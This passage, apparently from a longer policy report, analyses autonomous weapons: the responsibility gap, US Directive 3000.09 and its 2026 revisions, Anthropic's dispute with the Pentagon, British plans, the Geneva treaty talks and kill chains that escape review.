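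A governor works best with rules that programmers can state exactly, such as a ban on striking listed hospitals. That ban works only if the lists are correct. Software will also carry out an unlawful order that its rules do not cover, whereas a soldier might refuse.

### Who answers for a mistake

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime, such as deliberately bombing soldiers trying to surrender. He considers the programmers, the commander and the machine.

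The programmers built a system to make its own choices, so they could not foresee each one. The commander who sent it did not choose that attack and could not control it. The machine made the choice, but punishing it would be meaningless. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so using such weapons is wrong if nobody can be.

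Himmelreich (2019) disputes the premise that commanders lack the necessary control. A commander who releases a weapon into a valley full of refugees has a great deal of control over whether it harms civilians, even if he doesn't choose which ones. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), finds Sparrow's idea of the machine incoherent, because Sparrow describes it as making genuine decisions but bearing no responsibility for them.

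The law may also fill some of the gap. The legal scholar John Danaher points out in IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* that courts have long dealt with people who use others to do wrong, and some of the legal doctrines for those cases could apply to people who deploy autonomous weapons. Other philosophers have suggested that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. That would give courts someone to punish, but it might be unfair if that person could not have prevented the crime.

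These replies work well for weapons with narrow limits. A commander who authorises attacks on launchers in one valley until noon can reasonably answer for what follows. They work less well for an agent that sets its own subgoals and learns during the operation, because the commander has less basis for predicting what it will do.

Keeping a human approver does not solve the problem either. An officer who has 20 seconds and no access to the evidence may get the blame for a decision he could not really make, while those who set the pace avoid it. Responsibility also depends on records and on institutions willing to use them, whether or not a person approved the strike, as the unpublished Minab inquiry shows.

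### The tactical and operational levels

At the tactical level, the case for replacing human decision-makers is strong in defence against missiles in flight. A person who has seconds to decide and no better information than the computer mostly adds delay. People should still decide where and when the automatic mode applies, and should limit it much more tightly when friendly aircraft are nearby.

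There is almost no case for replacing human decision-makers in attacks on buildings. The target does not move, the attacker usually chooses the time, and many of the worst errors are in data that a person could check. Yet humans are likely to be replaced in practice, because long lists of similar targets encourage people to approve strikes without looking. The question is harder for moving ground targets, because a human check will sometimes let a launcher escape. Whether that is worse than hitting the wrong truck depends on what the launcher is about to do.

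The bottleneck argument is much weaker at the operational level, where a commander who makes ten major decisions a day can give each an hour. The data are often sparse and the aims conflict, which puts the work near the bottom right of Goldfarb and Lindsay's table. Omissions like those in the mission-analysis test of language models would do the most damage at this level.

Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, colleagues of Hill and Gerras at the Army War College, disagree with them. Drawing on repeated wargames, they say that AI is good at processing data and speeding up work but cannot master command. They warn of fast decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous, according to War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*. Their evidence is their experience as two instructors, without published measurements.

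Software can also create urgency where none existed. In a fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine, an AI drafts strike orders before the commander has made a decision, then gives her 60 seconds to authorise them. A real commander should ask who set the deadline, and whether it was made necessary by the enemy's actions or only by the program's design.

Tactical decisions can also add up to an operational decision that nobody made. If software proposes one bridge a day as a target and officers approve each strike on its merits, after 12 days the army may have no way across the river for its own advance. To prevent this, a commander has to limit what kinds of target the software may propose and how many it may propose each day. If 21 reviewers are on duty at all times and each spends 30 minutes on a target, the limit would be 1,008 targets a day.

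## Rules on who decides: US doctrine, British plans and the Geneva talks

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, does not limit how many targets software may propose in a day or require that officers get a set time, such as half an hour, to check each one. A commander who wants either limit has to set it. The directive also has no general requirement for a human in the loop, although officials often talk as if it did. British officials are considering looser rules for their own forces. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument but did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

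### How the directive sorts weapons

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can watch it and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

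A specific group means something like one particular formation of tanks, not all tanks of one model. A drone sent to destroy the four tanks crossing a bridge is semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any tank of that model in the valley is autonomous. Scout AI's order to destroy "the red vehicle" could fit either category, depending on whether it referred to one known truck or any red vehicle on the road.

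Software can do a great deal in a semi-autonomous weapon. It may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the weapon in, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. Here is how the directive would probably classify some familiar cases if American forces used them:

| Case | Who selects the target | Category | Senior review |
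|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a lorry its pilot marked | Pilot | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Drone that searches a valley for any armoured vehicle | Software | Autonomous | Required |
| Supervised air defence that fires at missiles aimed at a base | Software | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not required |
| Program that ranks targets for an officer | Officer | Probably not a weapon system | Not required |

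### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate", which makes the standard flexible. For a missile defence battery, appropriate judgement might mean deciding when to switch on the automatic mode. For an attack on a building, it might include examining a recent image. But this flexibility also allows an official to approve almost any arrangement as appropriate.

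Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the United States does not require a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often say it does. The US directive supports him, since it sets out a process for approving weapons that select their own targets.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it could go on attacking within its time and area limits but would have to break off once it reached them. If the commander cancels the attack after the link has failed, the directive does not settle whether the commander's original intentions or new ones count.

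Controls must also be easy for trained operators to understand and must give clear feedback on the system's status. Better feedback might have saved the pilot of the F/A-18 shot down in 2003 if, as Hawley reports, the tactical director didn't realise that readying the launchers would make them fire. Developers must also test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures.

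### Two rounds of senior approval

An autonomous weapon that falls outside the exemptions needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that it accounts for the danger to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding, arrangements must also be in place to monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

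The directive requires a new review after any substantial change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures. This rule is sensible given how engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from an older system. However, a system like Patriot would probably be exempt, because the directive excuses supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they are meant to hit objects rather than people. The case for automatic firing is strongest for these defences, but they also caused the best-documented accidents. They still have to pass ordinary testing and legal review.

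The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Such requests are most likely in wartime, when commanders have the least time to find a weapon's faults in trials.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, and outsiders know about it mainly from a Bloomberg story, also carried by NDTV. Bloomberg had reviewed the changes.

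A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as human in the loop, with a human initiating actions. It predicts systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, and says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The forecast that AI will initiate actions is less clear than the one about complete autonomy, because an "action" could mean sending a drone to photograph a wood or firing at whatever the drone finds there.

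The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting states that it "is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, timing and effects of attacks in their area. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

A Pentagon official asked about the document told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future, so the two don't strictly conflict. But "always" is hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless the critical decision is the one to switch that mode on. The official did not define "critical". The statement is also not a rule, and the Pentagon could change the practice without amending the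 directive.

### A 90-day deadline

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. No new edition appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new text quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 edition is therefore the latest that outsiders can examine, but it may no longer be in force.

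The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. Trump ordered that military AI be "controllable", which he defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. He accused America's competitors of showing little regard for human oversight but set no level of oversight for American weapons, and the memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". He also told agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Officials who want faster fielding could argue that a second round of senior approval is one such barrier.

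In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked whether it had studied the risks properly before such a quick revision. He raised the danger of friendly fire, including from software that only recommends targets. He also feared that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an accident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. The second concern is unusual in this debate because it gives a military reason for caution, apart from any moral one.

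A dispute over the human-judgement standard began before the memorandum. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that a Pentagon AI memo of January had "apparently" removed the standard. That probably goes too far, because a strategy memo can show that leaders care less about a rule but doesn't by itself cancel a directive. Bloomberg still described the standard as current policy in June.

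Congress could make the standard harder to remove by putting it in a statute, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but cannot amend a law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require designs that leave people with ultimate responsibility for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But a law that copied the phrase without defining it would preserve the ambiguity.

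### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its approved mission is to bring the services and industry together to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems.

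In early December the command was still a plan. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise its creation. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says instead that the president can create the command himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm the commander. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with less power over purchasing.

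The command's published mission does not address who approves an attack, but its purchases could still influence that. A force that adds thousands of drones but no pilots has a strong reason to let software select targets, as Ukraine's experience suggests. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon set up an autonomous warfare group in late 2025 with $225 million, then requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027, roughly 240 times as much. Congress may not grant the whole request.

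### Anthropic's red line

While officials argued over the Pentagon's own rules, Anthropic, one of its suppliers, tried to impose a stricter one. The company, whose model Claude was used in Maven, refused to let the military use its technology for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The company also insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better test results could resolve the concern about reliability, but not the separate objection about who should decide.

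The administration holds that a private company should not be able to veto military operations. Under Trump's memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, block, disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. The concern is reasonable, since a crew under attack cannot negotiate with a supplier. But a limit written into a contract before a war is different from a switch that turns software off during it, because the Pentagon can refuse the contract and buy from another supplier.

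The Pentagon barred Anthropic after the dispute peaked in February and March. In June, Bloomberg still described the company as providing tools to classified networks, so the ban had apparently not taken full effect. The June memorandum hardened the government's position. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets it as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is somewhat narrower. It applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, and agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year.

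Even if Anthropic had won, its limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have applied to most of the systems used in the Iran war. A model that ranks targets for an officer does not select and engage them without human involvement, even if the officer approves each one in 20 seconds. Both the company's limit and the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon depend on whether a human takes part, not on how much that person contributes.

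### Britain considers dropping a requirement

British defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to a Financial Times report cited in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are debating similar changes.

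The official's reason, like the claim that China will automate whatever others do, can justify faster defences but not hastier attacks on buildings. Jamming is a better reason, because even a scrupulous enemy could cut a British drone's link.

Existing British policy is less strict than the word "always" suggests. The standard in the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 rules is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. A related British document refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgement and clear human responsibility. A lawyer could argue that none of this wording requires a person to choose every target. Dropping the requirement might therefore change what British ministers promise more than what the rules prohibit,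 though commanders and manufacturers would probably take it as permission to automate further.

In June, officials were reported only to be considering the change. By November, Overton (2026) was writing about British plans for autonomous targeting in *Autonomous military targeting*, a piece for the charity Action on Armed Violence. Overton connects these plans with the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. The connection matters because a ministry that doesn't count the civilians its attacks kill cannot find out whether software has made those attacks more or less accurate.

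### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively cruel effects. Its members hold a review conference every five years. The latest opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November with a mandate for a group of government experts to develop an instrument within two years. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews.

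UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. This would outlaw a drone that picked out soldiers by itself but allow a missile defence battery, with limits on its use.

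Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. They argued that states had already clarified the main issues and that armies would soon depend on the weapons. The pace of American policy gives that argument some force, since Trump's memorandum means the Pentagon is due to review its directive twice before the experts' two years are up.

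Support for negotiations is broad. In October, 163 of the UN's 193 members backed a call for them in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision, and Human Rights Watch says some states have used this to prevent progress.

In earlier rounds of the talks, the United States and Russia argued that the existing law of war was enough. That law already forbids deliberate or indiscriminate attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. A treaty could also ban a type of weapon before it is used, so that a court would not have to work out afterwards what a commander expected the software to do.

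Enforcement is a more serious problem. An inspector can count missiles, but an army could update a drone's software so that it no longer needs a pilot to choose its targets. The 163 states could write a treaty among themselves without waiting for consensus. It would affect what their own forces buy and which weapons their allies can bring to joint operations, but it would not bind a major military power that refused to join. The two-year process keeps such powers in the talks but lets them delay or weaken the text.

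The negotiators also have to define lethal autonomous weapons, since no definition has international agreement. China's 2018 definition, which excluded any weapon a human could still switch off, would leave almost every existing system legal.

### A kill chain without an autonomous weapon

Suppose a drone films the missile launcher in its clearing. One program recognises the launcher, another assigns a howitzer, and the howitzer aims itself and fires an ordinary shell. Nobody approves the attack. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, unguided munitions or systems that are not weapon systems, so the drone, the shell and the two programs might each fall outside it. Yet combined, they select and engage a target without an operator, which meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

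A reviewer who looked at the whole arrangement ought to conclude that it needs senior approval, but it may not reach one. Under the directive, each military service submits the weapons it develops. If the Air Force owns the drone, the Army owns the howitzer and a tool like STITCHES connected them last week, neither service has developed the combination, and each may correctly report that its own part is not an autonomous weapon.

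Reviewing every combination separately is impractical, since even the small imaginary force described earlier had 600 possible chains against one target. Senior officials could instead review the limits on how software may combine the parts. One limit might forbid an attack on a lorry when the only evidence is a radar track. That rule would still apply if the software replaced a lost camera with a radar.

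Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want to close the gap by changing the definition of an autonomous weapon. Their definition would include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is part of a munition or is the software that commands one. They point out that the current definition is already based on what a system does, not what it consists of. This is the most direct remedy proposed, and it would cover the howitzer example. Bondar and Mande also want the United States to build such software faster and start experimenting with it now.

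The scope of their proposal is less clear. They also write that the directive would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction, which could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries to bombers. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and reviewing each one twice, at one review every working day, would take well over two years. The narrower definition is more practical, but it leaves out software that proposes a target for a person to approve. Maven and the agent network for battle management would fall outside it, at least while a person approves each strike.

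This is the larger gap, because a person can meet the definition of human selection with a click and little judgement. As far as the public evidence shows, officers at Minab selected the building, the missile flew to it, and no weapon exceeded its authority. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so it could in principle forbid hasty approvals. But it governs the design and use of weapons, and the false information was in a database.

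Less formal rules do cover targeting software. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI, including oversight, testing and monitoring in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of how well the Pentagon follows them, said the memo indicates what people should do but is not a formal instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO questioned officials from ten projects, which included tools for identifying targets and for tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

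Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these failings are, and some were at an early stage. The staff shortage is more worrying because it affects every project. The office that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026. GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

A treaty negotiated in Geneva could have the same gap. Human Rights Watch describes autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human input. Lavender scored people from intelligence records, an officer approved the name and a pilot dropped the bomb, so neither the program nor the aircraft fits that description. Negotiators could cover such cases by attaching duties to the attack instead of the machine. For example, they could require every state to name the person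 who judged a target, keep the evidence that person saw, and ensure they had the time and authority to refuse. Those duties would apply whether an attack involved a single drone or a chain of twenty programs. They would also be harder to agree on, because they would restrict how armies already fight as well as the weapons they might build.
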